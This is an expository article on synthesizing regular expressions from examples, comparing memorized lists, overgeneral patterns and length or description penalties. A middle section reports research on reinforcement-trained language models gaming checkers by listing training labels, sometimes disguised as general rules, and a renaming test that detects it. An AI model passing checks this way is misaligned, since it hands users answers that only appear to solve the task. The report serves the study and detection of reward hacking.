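# Length and simplicity penalties for regular expressions synthesized from examples: listing the test strings versus accepting too much

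## What a regex checker tests, and two kinds of wrong answer that pass

A regular expression, or regex, is a short formula that describes a set of strings. The mathematician Stephen Kleene worked out the theory in the 1950s, and Unix text tools later brought regexes into everyday use. Programmers use them to search files, extract dates or phone numbers from text, and check that form entries have the right format.

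Regular expressions are fiddly to write by hand, so researchers have long worked on programs that write them from examples. The user supplies some strings that the expression should accept and some that it should reject, and the program looks for an expression that sorts them correctly. Language models are now used for the same task. Sorting the examples correctly is a weak requirement, because an expression can do it by listing the examples one by one or by accepting nearly everything. Researchers have tried to rule out both failures with scores that favour simpler or tighter expressions, but a score that discourages one may encourage the other. For example, a length penalty counts against the list, but it can also make a permissive expression score better than the correct one.

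### Notation

A *pattern*, from here on, is a regular expression that someone or something offers as an answer. Patterns combine a handful of parts:

- A literal character stands for itself, so `10` accepts the string 10.
- Square brackets hold a character class, which is a choice among single characters. `[01]` accepts 0 or 1, and `[a-z]` accepts any lowercase letter. A dot accepts any single character (by default, anything but a line break).
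- The vertical bar means "or": `cat|dog` accepts either word.
- Repetition signs act on whatever comes just before them. `*` means zero or more times, `+` one or more, `?` zero or one, and `{3}` exactly three, so `[a-z]{3}` accepts daf but not ab1.
- The anchors `^` and `$` stand for the start and the end of the string.

Papers in formal language theory use a plus sign for "or". The expression `10(0+1)*`, which a programmer would write as `10(0|1)*` or the shorter `10[01]*`, describes all strings of 0s and 1s that start with 10.

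That rule comes from a small example in the paper that launched the Regular Expression Inference Challenge, a public competition to find the cheapest regular expression that fits a given set of strings. Valizadeh, Gorinski and colleagues (2024), in *Correct and Optimal*, give seven *positive strings*, which a pattern must accept, and six *negative strings*, which it must reject:

- Positive: 10, 101, 100, 1010, 1011, 1000, 1001
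- Negative: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 11, 010

The laziest answer joins the positive strings with "or" signs: `10|101|100|1010|1011|1000|1001`. It runs to 30 characters.

Which strings this pattern accepts depends on how the program applies it. A *search* succeeds if the pattern fits anywhere inside the string, and a *full match* succeeds only if the pattern accounts for the whole string. Python also has an operation called *match*, which requires the fit to begin at the start of the string but not to reach the end, according to *4.2.2 Matching vs Searching*, an old page of Python's manual. Every item on the 30-character list contains 10, so under search the list accepts any string with 10 somewhere in it, including the negative string 010, and it fails. Under Python's match it accepts every string that starts with 10, which happens to be the correct rule, because the item `10` fits the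 first two characters and the fit can end there. Under full match it accepts exactly the seven listed strings.

Anchors make a search behave like a full match if parentheses group the alternatives, as in `^(10|101|100)$`. Without the parentheses, `^` applies only to the first alternative and `$` only to the last. Below, "accepts" means that the regex matches the whole string.

The *language* of a pattern r, written L(r), is the set of all strings that r accepts. Valizadeh and colleagues define it recursively, in the standard way. A single character a has the language {a}. L(r|s) is the union of L(r) and L(s). L(rs) contains every string formed by a string from L(r) followed by a string from L(s). L(r\*) contains every string formed by joining zero or more strings from L(r), so it always includes the empty string. By these rules, the language of the 30-character list has seven members, and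 the language of `10[01]*` has infinitely many.

Different patterns can have the same language. For example, `r|r` accepts exactly the strings that `r` accepts, and you can pad a pattern this way indefinitely. Length therefore depends on how a pattern is written, while permissiveness depends only on its language, so a score that measures one can be a poor measure of the other.

### The checker and its verdict

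A *checker* is a program that runs a pattern on the test strings and reports whether the pattern passes. The computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote one in a few lines of Python. It uses search, so a match anywhere in a string counts, and it collects every string that the pattern missed or wrongly matched. The pattern passes if the collection is empty.

Some checkers return only pass or fail. Others return the fraction of test strings that the pattern classified correctly, and the two results can differ widely. Valizadeh and colleagues tried StarChat-β, a 15.5-billion-parameter code model from 2023, on 23,489 test problems, keeping the best of ten attempts at each. Its patterns classified 63.2% of the strings correctly but solved only 0.4% of the problems completely.

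Scoring by the fraction of strings classified correctly can overrate weak patterns, because a pattern can get many strings right without capturing any of the rule. The pattern `.*` accepts everything, and it still scores 7/13, or 54%, on the thirteen strings above. It would score even higher, 0.77, on the scale used by Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*. They had language models infer regular expressions from labelled strings, and graded each attempt half on whether the expression compiled and half on the share of strings it classified correctly. They used the score to pick the best of several repair attempts, where only the ranking matters. As a training reward, it would give a fairly high score to a pattern that captures none of the rule.

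When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they use the checker's verdict as the reward. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. *ReSyn* (2026) describes this process for automatically checked tasks in general. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out that this training maximizes the probability that the checker accepts an answer. A wrong answer that passes therefore earns the same reward as a correct one.

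*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) automatically generates regex problems of this kind as training environments. It draws a random target pattern, samples positive strings from the target's language, and takes negative strings from other random patterns, discarding any that the target accepts. Its sample problem shows how loosely the strings can constrain the target. The positive strings are `Q\X`, G, IU, UG, RUYU, Y, H and BUE, and most people would guess "capital letters, and perhaps a backslash". The target was in effect `[9-a]+`, which matches one or more characters between 9 and lowercase a in the character table. That range includes the capitals and the backslash, but also the colon, the equals sign and the question mark. The guess still passes, because the target accepts every string the guess accepts, so no negative string could rule it out.

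### What passes on the thirteen strings

On the full set of thirteen strings, both the 30-character list and `10[01]*` pass. Valizadeh and colleagues call the list "correct but trivial" and treat it as overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting the examples at the expense of the rule behind them. Such a pattern is a *memorized list*, which accepts the positive test strings and little else, usually by joining them with the "or" sign. A memorized list can always be written, and under full match it passes as long as no string carries both labels. Valizadeh and colleagues ran it as a baseline, and it passed all 23,489 test problems. They therefore rank entrants by how often they find a pattern of minimal cost, not by how often they pass.

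In this example, the list is also harder to catch than it looks, because the seven positives happen to be every binary string of up to four characters that starts with 10. The list and the rule therefore agree on all 31 binary strings of that length or shorter, so adding all of them to the test set would not distinguish the two. A *counterexample* is a string on which the proposed pattern and the intended rule disagree, and the shortest ones, such as 10000, have five characters.

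Removing 00, 11 and 010 from the negatives leaves the empty string, 0 and 1. These have at most one character and every positive has at least two, so `..+`, which accepts any string of two or more characters, passes. It is an *overgeneral pattern*, meaning that it accepts many strings that the intended rule would reject. Three quarters of the binary strings it accepts do not start with 10.

If we remove the last three negatives as well, `.*` passes, at a length of two characters. Without negative strings, a checker cannot penalize a pattern for accepting too much. More positives would not help, since `.*` accepts those too. Valizadeh and colleagues cite a 1967 theoretical result by E. Mark Gold that nobody can learn regular languages in general from positive examples alone, even from an endless supply of them.

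The original six negatives do not rule out every pattern that accepts too much. The pattern `1.*0.*` accepts any string that starts with 1 and has a 0 somewhere later. It passes on all thirteen strings, yet it accepts 110, 1110 and many others that the rule rejects. The table compares the five patterns, and its last column shows how many of the 32 binary strings of length five each one accepts.

| Pattern | Characters | All six negatives | Only empty, 0 and 1 | No negatives | Length-5 strings accepted |
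|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the seven positives | 30 | passes | passes | passes | 0 |
| `10[01]*` (the intended rule) | 7 | passes | passes | passes | 8 |
| `1.*0.*` | 6 | passes | passes | passes | 15 |
| `..+` | 3 | 3 errors | passes | passes | 32 |
| `.*` | 2 | 6 errors | 3 errors | passes | 32 |

These five are a tiny sample of what could pass. Of the 31 binary strings with four characters or fewer, the test set labels thirteen and leaves eighteen open. Every finite set of strings has a pattern that matches exactly that set, so there is a passing pattern for each of the 2^18 = 262,144 ways of labelling those eighteen, even without considering longer strings. *Search-Based Regular Expression Inference on a GPU* (Valizadeh and Berger, 2023) describes a solver that makes use of this fact. Leaving cost aside, the solver can treat two expressions as equal whenever they give the same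 answers on the example strings, which greatly reduces the search. But this also makes the intended rule hard to identify, because `10[01]*` and the memorized list give the same answers on those strings.

A longer test set rules out more patterns, but infinitely many languages still fit any finite set. People who write examples by hand tend to supply only a few, and Ouyang (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Regular Expressions from Human-Generated Example Strings*, warns that those few may not narrow the choice enough. To choose among the patterns that pass, researchers have mostly used three kinds of score. A *length penalty* is a deduction that grows with the written size of the pattern; the Challenge's search for a minimal-cost pattern is a strict version of it. A *description length* adds the length of the encoded pattern to the length of the examples when encoded using that pattern. A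 *generality score* measures how many strings a pattern accepts, regardless of how it is written.

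## Patterns that only list the test strings

Let P be the set of positive test strings. In the strict sense, a memorized list is a pattern r with L(r) = P. If the labels are correct, such a pattern errs only by rejecting strings that the intended rule accepts. Looser versions accept P plus some extra strings, which match because of how the pattern is built rather than because of anything the examples have in common. These versions can also accept strings that the rule rejects.

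### Ways to write the list

The plain alternation, `10|101|100|1010|1011|1000|1001`, is the easiest form to recognize. The same seven strings can be written more compactly, for example by starting from a prefix tree, a diagram that stores strings by merging their common beginnings. Each edge carries one character, and the tree branches where two strings first differ. Bex, Gelade and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Deterministic Regular Expressions for the Inference of Schemas from XML Data*, use such a tree to turn any finite set of strings into a regex. They write an "or" where the tree branches and otherwise write the characters one after another. Where one string ends and others continue, they put a question mark on the continuation. For the strings a, aab, abc and aac, this gives `a(bc|a(b|c))?`.

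The method gives `10(0(0|1)?|1(0|1)?)?` for the seven positives, which has 20 characters instead of 30. The continuations after 100 and 101 are identical, so we can merge them into `10([01][01]?)?`, and a repetition count shortens this to `10[01]{0,2}`, which has 11 characters and no "or" sign. This pattern reads like a rule (10, then at most two more digits), but it matches exactly the seven test strings.

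Some tools produce lists on purpose. Peter M. Stahl's *grex* turns the user's strings into an automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and moves between states. *grex* then merges the states that behave alike and converts the result into a regex. By default, the regex accepts only the given strings. From "I ♥ cake" and "I ♥ cookies" it produces `^I ♥ c(?:ookies|ake)$`, where `(?:` opens a group. Stahl presents the output as a first draft for a person to inspect.

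Banning free use of the "or" sign doesn't rule out lists either. *Regex+* (Barbone, Pertseva and colleagues, 2022) gives the example `(epertsev)?(jrudek)?(mbarbone)?@ucsd\.edu`, which covers three email addresses by making each name optional. The pattern therefore accepts 2³ = 8 strings, including `@ucsd.edu` and `epertsevjrudek@ucsd.edu`. With twenty different names, the same construction could accept about a million strings, nearly all of them unwanted.

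Finally, adding a general branch that matches no test string can pad a list. The pattern `10|101|100|1010|1011|1000|1001|000.*` also accepts every string that starts with 000. None of the thirteen test strings starts that way, so the verdict stays the same, but the language is now infinite. Padding with `10000[01]*` instead is less conspicuous, because the intended rule accepts those strings too. The padded list then correctly accepts one in eight of the longer strings that start with 10 and wrongly rejects the rest.

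A pattern can list the negative strings instead. The notation of Valizadeh and colleagues includes a complement sign, ~, which accepts whatever the expression after it rejects. So `~(ε|0|1|00|11|010)`, where ε is the empty string, accepts everything except the six negative strings and passes all thirteen tests. This pattern is overgeneral, even though it is made by copying out test strings, like the list of positives.

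### When the list is the right answer

Sometimes the correct pattern is a list of strings. *RFC 2068 ABNF Productions*, a copy of the grammar for an early version of HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers use, defines the abbreviated weekday in a date as one of seven alternatives, or `Mon|Tue|Wed|Thu|Fri|Sat|Sun` in regex notation. A more general pattern would be worse because it would also accept strings that aren't weekday abbreviations. The same grammar defines a time of day more generally, as three pairs of digits separated by colons, which accepts 99:99:99 even though a comment beside the definition gives the range as 00:00:00 to 23:59:59.

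HTTP methods, the words such as GET and POST that specify the kind of request sent to a server, are a less tidy case. In June 2026, the RFC Editor's *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026) announced a new standard method, QUERY. It was the first addition since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). A regex that listed the standard methods correctly in May was therefore incomplete by July.

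The HTTP grammar leaves the set of methods open. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) quotes the definition from a 2014 version of the standard as `method = token`, and a token is any unbroken run of permitted characters. A pattern that lists methods is right for a server that should accept only the methods it supports, but wrong for a program that should recognize any well-formed request.

Inspecting a pattern therefore cannot settle whether it is a memorized list. Suppose the positive strings are the seven weekday abbreviations, the negatives are "monday" and "42", and the synthesized pattern lists the seven abbreviations. The pattern is correct if the user wanted weekdays, but it is a memorized list if the user wanted any capital letter followed by two lowercase letters. The pattern and the test strings are the same in both cases, so a program that checks only these must return the same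 verdict for both and will be wrong in one. People rarely notice the problem because they already know the days of the week.

The problem is closely related to Gold's result about learning from positive examples alone. A learner who sees only positive strings can never rule out that the strings so far are the whole language. Bex and colleagues use the prefix tree to extend the result to deterministic regexes, in which a program reading from left to right can always determine which part of the pattern the next character matches. Every finite set of strings has a deterministic regex that accepts exactly that set, so requiring determinism still allows patterns that only list the examples.

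Extra information can separate the cases, but it has to suit the task. If the user holds back Sat and Sun, a list of the other five days fails on the held-out strings, while a solver who recognizes the days of the week can still write all seven. But if the strings are arbitrary product codes, no solver could guess the held-out ones, so every solver would fail.

In the Regular Expression Inference Challenge, Valizadeh and colleagues draw the positive and negative strings at random, so there is no hidden rule for the list to miss. The only objection to the list is its cost, and it was among the lowest-cost passing answers in only 111 of the 23,489 test problems.

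### Detectors that read the pattern

A designer might still try to catch most memorized lists with a rough test, accepting some mistakes. The table shows four such tests. The *literal share* is the fraction of the pattern's characters that stand for themselves and are outside square brackets and repetition counts. In the weekday example, P is the seven day names.

| Pattern | Has an "or" sign | Finite language | Language equals P | Literal share |
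|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of the seven binary positives | yes | yes | yes | 80% |
| The same list from the prefix tree | yes | yes | yes | 40% |
| `10[01]{0,2}` | no | yes | yes | 18% |
| Plain list padded with `000.*` | yes | no | no | 75% |
| `10[01]*` (the intended rule) | no | no | no | 29% |
| List of the seven weekday names (correct) | yes | yes | yes | 78% |
| `[0-9]{2}:[0-9]{2}:[0-9]{2}` (clock times) | no | yes | no | 8% |

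Looking for an "or" sign is the crudest test, and the 11-character version of the list evades it.

Testing for a finite language is more robust because the result doesn't depend on how the pattern is written. A program can convert the pattern to an automaton and check whether any path to an accepting state contains a loop. But many useful formats have a fixed length, so their languages are finite too. The clock pattern, for example, accepts exactly a million strings without listing them. The test also misses the padded list, which avoids detection by adding six characters.

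Comparing the language with P gives the fewest false alarms and catches every strict memorized list, however compactly written. It is also the easiest test to evade, because a pattern only has to accept one extra string, which adding `|10000` to the plain list would achieve. The designer could loosen the test to flag any pattern that accepts, say, no more than twice as many strings as P contains. But with just three examples, the chain of optional names accepts eight strings, which is over the limit of six, so the looser test misses it.

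The literal share does worst, because it ranks `10[01]{0,2}`, a memorized list, as less list-like than the correct rule. Stahl's tool produces more extreme cases. Given the letters a, c, d, e and f, it returns `^[ac-f]$`, which has no literal characters outside the brackets.

Combining the tests would catch more wrong answers, but it would not help with the weekday names, which get the same result as the plain binary list on the first three tests and differ from it by two percentage points on the fourth.

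### Evidence that trained models write lists

The lists discussed so far were either hypothetical or produced by tools designed to make them. Liu and colleagues observed that language models sometimes write overly specific regexes when they have few examples. The best evidence that training can teach a model to list its examples comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which studied a related task involving logical rules about trains rather than regexes.

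Each of the 1,000 tasks describes some trains and their cars, for example that train0 has a car car0 and that car0 is red. Every train is labeled eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a rule that separates the two groups. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The model can also just list each train's label, starting with "train0 is eastbound". An ordinary checker accepts both answers because it only compares the labels.

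To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues check the same answer again on a copy of the task with the names changed. For example, train0 might become t1 and car0 might become c1, while the colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train in the copy is called train0. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a *shortcut*. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on models whose internals are secret.

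The shortcuts came only from models trained by reinforcement learning on checkers' verdicts. Eight models not trained this way, among them GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced none. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced none at its low setting for reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Shortcuts were also more common on harder tasks, with 40 across all models in complexity levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. The detailed table differs from these totals by one in places.

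The number of shortcuts varied widely between models. GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model of its generation in the test, took 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, while the full GPT-5 took only four. In the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5-nano found a genuine rule 3% of the time and took a shortcut on 184 of 250 tasks. An ordinary checker would have counted both as correct, giving GPT-5-nano about 77% and wrongly ranking it above GPT-5, at about 50%.

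The comparison between trained and untrained models has three weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which group each of its models belongs in. The Ministral models wrote syntactically valid answers only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to take a shortcut. The Olmo developers do document this kind of training, but two of their three models took no shortcuts either. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, had a longer run of reinforcement learning than its predecessor and took 13 shortcuts.

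The shortcuts came in a blatant and a disguised form. In the blatant form, the model states that train0 is eastbound, that train1 is eastbound, and so on. GPT-5-mini did this for ten trains on one task. In the disguised form, the answer is phrased as a rule but names particular objects. GPT-5, for example, wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of a list of named cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. A regular expression can similarly list the test strings in a plain alternation or rearrange the list to look general. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal the shortcut. The final answers can't show whether it does, because the prompt asked for a rule, and a model with only a list might phrase it as a rule for that reason alone.

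The prompt also specified a *minimal* rule that captures the underlying pattern. Listing ten trains is not minimal, so these answers did not follow the instruction. But neither check measured length, so the instruction did not act as a length penalty, and the list got full marks on the ordinary check.

To find out whether the checker could cause the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B on the train tasks. The runs differed only in whether the reward came from the ordinary checker or the renaming checker. They scored both copies with both checkers throughout, on a scale up to 10. In the run rewarded by the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the run rewarded by the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

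This is much better evidence than the comparison between commercial models, because only the checker differed. It also helps explain why the Olmo models took no shortcuts, since reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce lists but can when the reward comes from a checker that accepts them. The experiment covers one run per checker, on one fairly small model and one type of task, so it doesn't show how quickly a larger model would learn to produce lists, or whether the same would happen with regexes.

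### What renaming would mean for a regex

Renaming characters consistently in the test strings doesn't distinguish a regex that lists those strings from one that expresses a general rule. Suppose we turn every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, so the positive strings 10 and 101 become 01 and 010. The memorized list fails on the new strings, but so does `10[01]*`, because its rule is about those particular characters. If we make the same swap inside the patterns, both pass.

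The renaming test works for trains because a train's name is separate from its attributes, and the designers know the names are irrelevant. A string has no name apart from its characters, which are also what the rule is about. A regex that lists the test strings is most like an answer that describes each eastbound train in full, such as "it has a short red car followed by a long blue one, or …". Renaming the trains leaves their attributes unchanged, so that answer still passes as long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions. The test therefore detects answers that list names, but not answers that list descriptions, as a memorized regex does.

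A designer who knows which part of a string is arbitrary can build a better checker. For email addresses at one university, the checker can replace the user names with other lowercase names and keep `@ucsd.edu`. The list of three names then fails and `[a-z]+@ucsd\.edu` passes. But changing the wrong part can make a correct pattern fail. Replacing every digit with a random digit is harmless for phone numbers, but not for strings that must start with 10. Replacing letters with random letters turns Mon into something like Kqe, so the correct list of weekdays fails.

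In each case, whoever chooses the replacement decides which strings the rule should treat alike, and that requires knowing part of the rule. Someone who knows the whole rule, such as the person who generates an artificial task, can draw new strings from the rule's language and label them instead of renaming anything. So for a regex, the nearest equivalent of renaming is a test on held-out strings.

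## Penalizing length: what is counted and when the list loses

Many checkers have no held-out strings to test with, but they can still penalize length, which requires only the pattern itself. The plain list of the seven binary positives is over four times as long as the rule `10[01]*`, so any sizeable length penalty favours the rule. How reliably this works elsewhere depends on what the designer counts, how many test strings there are, and how much they have in common.

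### Four ways to measure size

*Enumerating regular expressions and their languages* (Gruber, Lee and Shallit, 2012) compares three measures on the textbook expression `(0+10)*(1+ε)`, which describes all binary strings without two consecutive 1s.

- *Ordinary length* counts every character, including parentheses. The expression has 12.
- The *node count* treats the expression as a tree, with characters at the leaves and operators at the branching points. Parentheses disappear, but joining two parts end to end counts as an operator, although nobody writes a sign for it. The expression has 10 nodes.
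- *Alphabetic width* counts only the characters that can appear in the strings themselves. The expression has 4.

A designer can also set a separate price for each operator, for example to make "or" expensive because plain lists depend on it.

For textbook expressions without redundant parts, the first three measures agree up to a constant factor. Gruber and colleagues quote a theorem that the ordinary length is at most 11 times the alphabetic width. With a factor that large, two measures can easily rank the same pair of patterns in opposite orders. The table gives the measurements for four patterns that pass on the thirteen binary strings. For the last three columns, I expand `[01]` and the dot to `(0|1)`, and the repetition count to nested question marks. The last column is a weighted sum, with weights of 20 for each character, `*` or `?`, 5 for each join and 30 for each "or".

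| Pattern | Characters | Alphabetic width | Nodes | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `10[01]*` (the intended rule) | 7 | 4 | 8 | 140 |
| `1.*0.*` (overgeneral) | 6 | 6 | 13 | 235 |
| `10[01]{0,2}` (compact list) | 11 | 6 | 13 | 235 |
| Plain list of the seven positives | 30 | 24 | 47 | 745 |

The overgeneral pattern is one character shorter than the rule, but the rule wins comfortably on every other measure. The main reason is that `[01]` takes four characters and a dot takes one, although they match the same characters in binary strings. Counting each as a single leaf narrows the gap in nodes, but the rule still has fewer, with six to the overgeneral pattern's nine. The plain list comes last on every measure.

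Padding a pattern raises its penalty under all four measures. A scorer could instead penalize the length of the shortest pattern with the same language, which is how *A Layered Implementation Framework for Regular Languages* (2025) defines the size of a language. It computes shortest expressions for every language over a two-letter alphabet, but only up to size 15. Finding the shortest expression in general is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems discussed below. In practice, scorers penalize the length of the pattern as written.

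### Finding the cheapest pattern that fits

*Minimal-cost inference*, the strict version of a length penalty, is the search for a pattern with the lowest penalty among those that classify every example correctly. A pattern with even one error is rejected, however low its penalty. Lacombe and colleagues also put correctness first in their training tasks, applying the length penalty only at 100% accuracy.

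In *Synthesizing Regular Expressions from Examples for Introductory Automata Assignments*, Lee, So and Oh (2016) built AlphaRegex, a tool of this kind for students. Its cost function assigns one weight to characters and a separate weight to each of "or", joining and `*`. They gave "or" a higher weight than joining because they thought joined patterns were less likely to overfit. They also assumed, citing Occam's razor, that simpler patterns are more general.

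AlphaRegex starts with a blank and fills it in step by step, always working on the simplest unfinished pattern. To save time, it discards unfinished patterns that can't succeed. It first fills every blank with `(0|1)*`, which accepts everything. If the result still rejects a positive string, every other filling will too. It then fills the blanks with the empty language, and if the result still accepts a negative string, so will every other filling. AlphaRegex solved 25 problems, mostly from textbooks, in an average of 6.7 seconds with these checks and 284.8 seconds without them.

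In one problem, students had to write a regular expression for the binary strings with exactly one pair of consecutive 0s. Their most common answer was `1*(01)*1*001*(10)*1*`, and AlphaRegex found `(0?1)*00(10?)*`, which is six characters shorter. The students' answer is wrong, although Lee and colleagues present it as correct but clumsy. It rejects 0110100, which has exactly one such pair. The shorter pattern accepts that string, so searching for a short expression also produced a more accurate one here.

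*Search-Based Regular Expression Inference on a GPU* compares AlphaRegex with an exact solver, Paresy, and finds that AlphaRegex missed the minimum cost on nearly a quarter of its own problems. Paresy builds up languages in order of increasing cost and stops at the first one that fits, so it never has to search beyond the cost of the plain list. The reported costs match the values in the table above.

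On the last problem, "at most one pair of consecutive 1s", AlphaRegex returned a correct pattern with a cost of 265 because its search missed a lower-cost one. Paresy found that pattern, `0|((1|00)(0|1))*`, which has a cost of 240 and fits all ten examples but wrongly accepts 1111.

AlphaRegex did reach the minimum on the problem before that one, but its answer is wrong. The rule is that every pair of adjacent 0s comes before any pair of adjacent 1s. Its pattern, `0?((01)?10?)*`, rejects 00, which obeys the rule, and accepts 110011, which breaks it. The problem had 18 examples, among the most in the set.

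#### The Regular Expression Inference Challenge

In the Challenge, Valizadeh and colleagues use a cost function with eight weights, one for a character and one for each of seven operators, including complement and intersection. Setting every weight to 1 gives the node count. In two of the four datasets, each set of strings also comes with 19 random sets of weights, ranging from 1 to 49, so a solver can't simply learn to minimize one cost function.

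| Baseline | Passes all strings | Passes at minimal cost | Average cost of passing answers, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 100% | 0.5% | 3.86 |
| Best match among the training expressions | 97.5% | 17.3% | 1.07 |
| ReGPT, best of 1,000 attempts | 85.9% | 13.5% | 1.09 |
| StarChat-β, best of 10 attempts | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 2.16 |

Valizadeh and colleagues trained ReGPT, a small language model with about 300 million parameters, on the Challenge data. The second baseline does no learning. It tries every expression from the training data and keeps the one that classifies the most strings correctly, breaking ties by the lowest penalty.

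The pass rates are high in large part because the same strings recur in training and test problems with different penalty weights. On the two datasets with only uniform weights, the second baseline passed about half of the problems and ReGPT passed 10% and 16%.

The results suggest that a pattern with a much lower penalty than the list is far easier to find than the pattern with the lowest penalty. A designer who only wants to discourage memorized lists doesn't need the lowest. A pattern with a penalty 7% above the minimum is still far below the average list, whose penalty is nearly four times the minimum. But the Challenge has no hidden rules, so these figures can't show whether low-penalty patterns would recover one.

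#### ReSyn and the difficulty of finding the minimum

Valizadeh and colleagues cite older results that a close variant of minimal-cost inference is NP-hard, even to approximate. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *ReSyn*, a regex synthesizer from March 2026 that shares its name with the reinforcement learning work mentioned earlier, comes with a proof for a simpler version of the problem. Its developers, Seongmin Kim, Hyunjoon Cheon and colleagues, ignore operators and look for the pattern with the fewest symbols that accepts all the positive strings, with no negative strings and a finite language.

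The proof links this task to the *shortest common supersequence* problem, which is to find the shortest string that contains each given string's characters in order, possibly with others in between. For http and ftps, one answer is hfttps, with six characters. Making the unshared characters optional gives `h?f?tt?ps?`, which accepts both strings and has six symbols.

No pattern without repetition can use fewer symbols. Any string it accepts uses some of its symbols from left to right, so all its symbols written in order form a common supersequence. The fewest symbols such a pattern can have is therefore the length of the shortest common supersequence, which is NP-hard to find for an arbitrary number of strings. This holds only without repetition, because `[fhpst]{4}` accepts both strings with only five distinct symbols.

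The proof also shows that this way of counting can favor an expression that accepts too much. The list `http|ftps` has eight symbols, more than the chain of optional letters, which accepts 16 strings, including `tp` and `hfttps`. If every character is counted, the list is shorter, with nine characters to the chain's ten.

Since exact minimization is impractical on large problems, *ReSyn* uses trained neural networks to split a problem into smaller ones. It can divide each string into consecutive segments and concatenate the resulting patterns, or sort the strings into groups and combine the patterns with "or". To avoid simply listing the strings, *ReSyn* rejects any split that would put every string in its own group and looks for one pattern that covers them all.

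On 1,752 real-world regexes from RegExLib, an online collection, adding this method to a small base model raised the share of problems with a passing pattern from 38.9% to 68.3%. Average length relative to the reference pattern fell from 5.72 to 3.88. But the developers score every failure as if the model had returned the plain list, so having fewer failures lowers the average even if the successful patterns are no shorter. Only 41.6% of all answers classified every held-out string correctly. GPT-5 produced passing patterns for 90.1% of the same problems, with an average relative length of 2.12, but its patterns classified every held-out string correctly only 48.9% of the time.

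### When the list becomes longer than the rule

A plain list grows with every new test string, while the rule stays the same length. Suppose there are n strings with an average of m characters, none of which needs escaping. The strings take up nm characters and the "or" signs n − 1. Anchoring the list as `^(…)$` adds four more, so the total is

nm + (n − 1) + 4 = n(m + 1) + 3.

If the rule has R characters and no "or" at the top level, anchoring adds only two characters. The list is longer than the anchored rule when n(m + 1) + 3 > R + 2, or n > (R − 1)/(m + 1).

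The rule `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}`, where `\d` stands for a digit, matches dates such as 2026-12-05 and has 17 characters without anchors. A single listed date has 10, so a length penalty favors the list when there is only one example. Two listed dates joined by `|` have 21, so the penalty favors the rule from two examples on.

More detailed rules need more examples. An IPv4 address, such as 192.168.0.1, consists of four numbers from 0 to 255. This pattern checks the range of each number:

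`((25[0-5]|2[0-4]\d|1\d\d|[1-9]?\d)\.){3}(25[0-5]|2[0-4]\d|1\d\d|[1-9]?\d)`

The rule has 73 characters. A randomly chosen address averages about 13.3 characters, or 16.3 with a backslash before each dot. A list of four such addresses has about 68 characters, which is shorter than the rule, and a list of five has about 85. If the test addresses are all as short as 8.8.8.8, the list is shorter than the rule with up to six addresses.

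The break-even point also depends on the measure. In textbook notation, `\d` becomes a choice among ten digits, with 19 nodes. The date rule then has 163 nodes, and a list of n dates has 20n − 1. By node count, the list is smaller than the rule for up to eight dates, whereas by character count it is already longer at two. A designer who uses node count with a large alphabet should therefore give character classes their own weight.

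These calculations assume that the list is a plain alternation, but a solver can compress test strings that resemble one another. The pattern `2026-12-0[1-9]` accepts exactly nine dates, from 1 to 9 December 2026. It has 14 characters, three fewer than the rule, while the plain list of the same dates has 98. If those nine dates are the test strings, a length penalty favours the memorized list over the rule.

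Adding more dates from the same month doesn't help. The pattern `2026-12-\d\d` has 12 characters and matches every date in December 2026, but rejects every date in any other month. A literal is often shorter than its generalization. For example, `2026` has four characters and `\d{4}` has five. A length penalty therefore favours copying any part that stays the same across the test strings.

Varying the examples helps the rule more than adding similar ones. Adding the same nine December dates from 2025 changes the compact list to `202[56]-12-0[1-9]`, which has 17 characters and ties with the rule. Adding the corresponding November dates as well gives `202[56]-1[12]-0[1-9]`, which has 20 characters and loses to the rule.

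### The theoretical case for short patterns

Learning theory offers a more general argument for brevity, often called the Occam bound. There are relatively few short patterns, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them will fit many random examples by luck.

Suppose the test strings and all future strings are independent draws from the same distribution. Call a pattern bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of the strings drawn from that distribution (ε here is an error rate, not the empty string). *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out the core of the argument for any finite set of hypotheses. Applied to patterns, it runs as follows:

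1. A particular bad pattern classifies one random string correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, and n independent strings with probability less than (1 − ε)^n.
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. With H patterns to choose from, the probability that any bad one fits all n examples is therefore at most H(1 − ε)^n.
3. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this probability is at most He^(−εn). To keep it below a chosen limit δ, it is enough that n ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)).
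4. With s available symbols, where s is at least 2, there are fewer than s^(L+1) patterns of at most L characters. So ln H is less than (L + 1) ln s.

Together these steps give

n ≥ (1/ε)((L + 1) ln s + ln(1/δ)).

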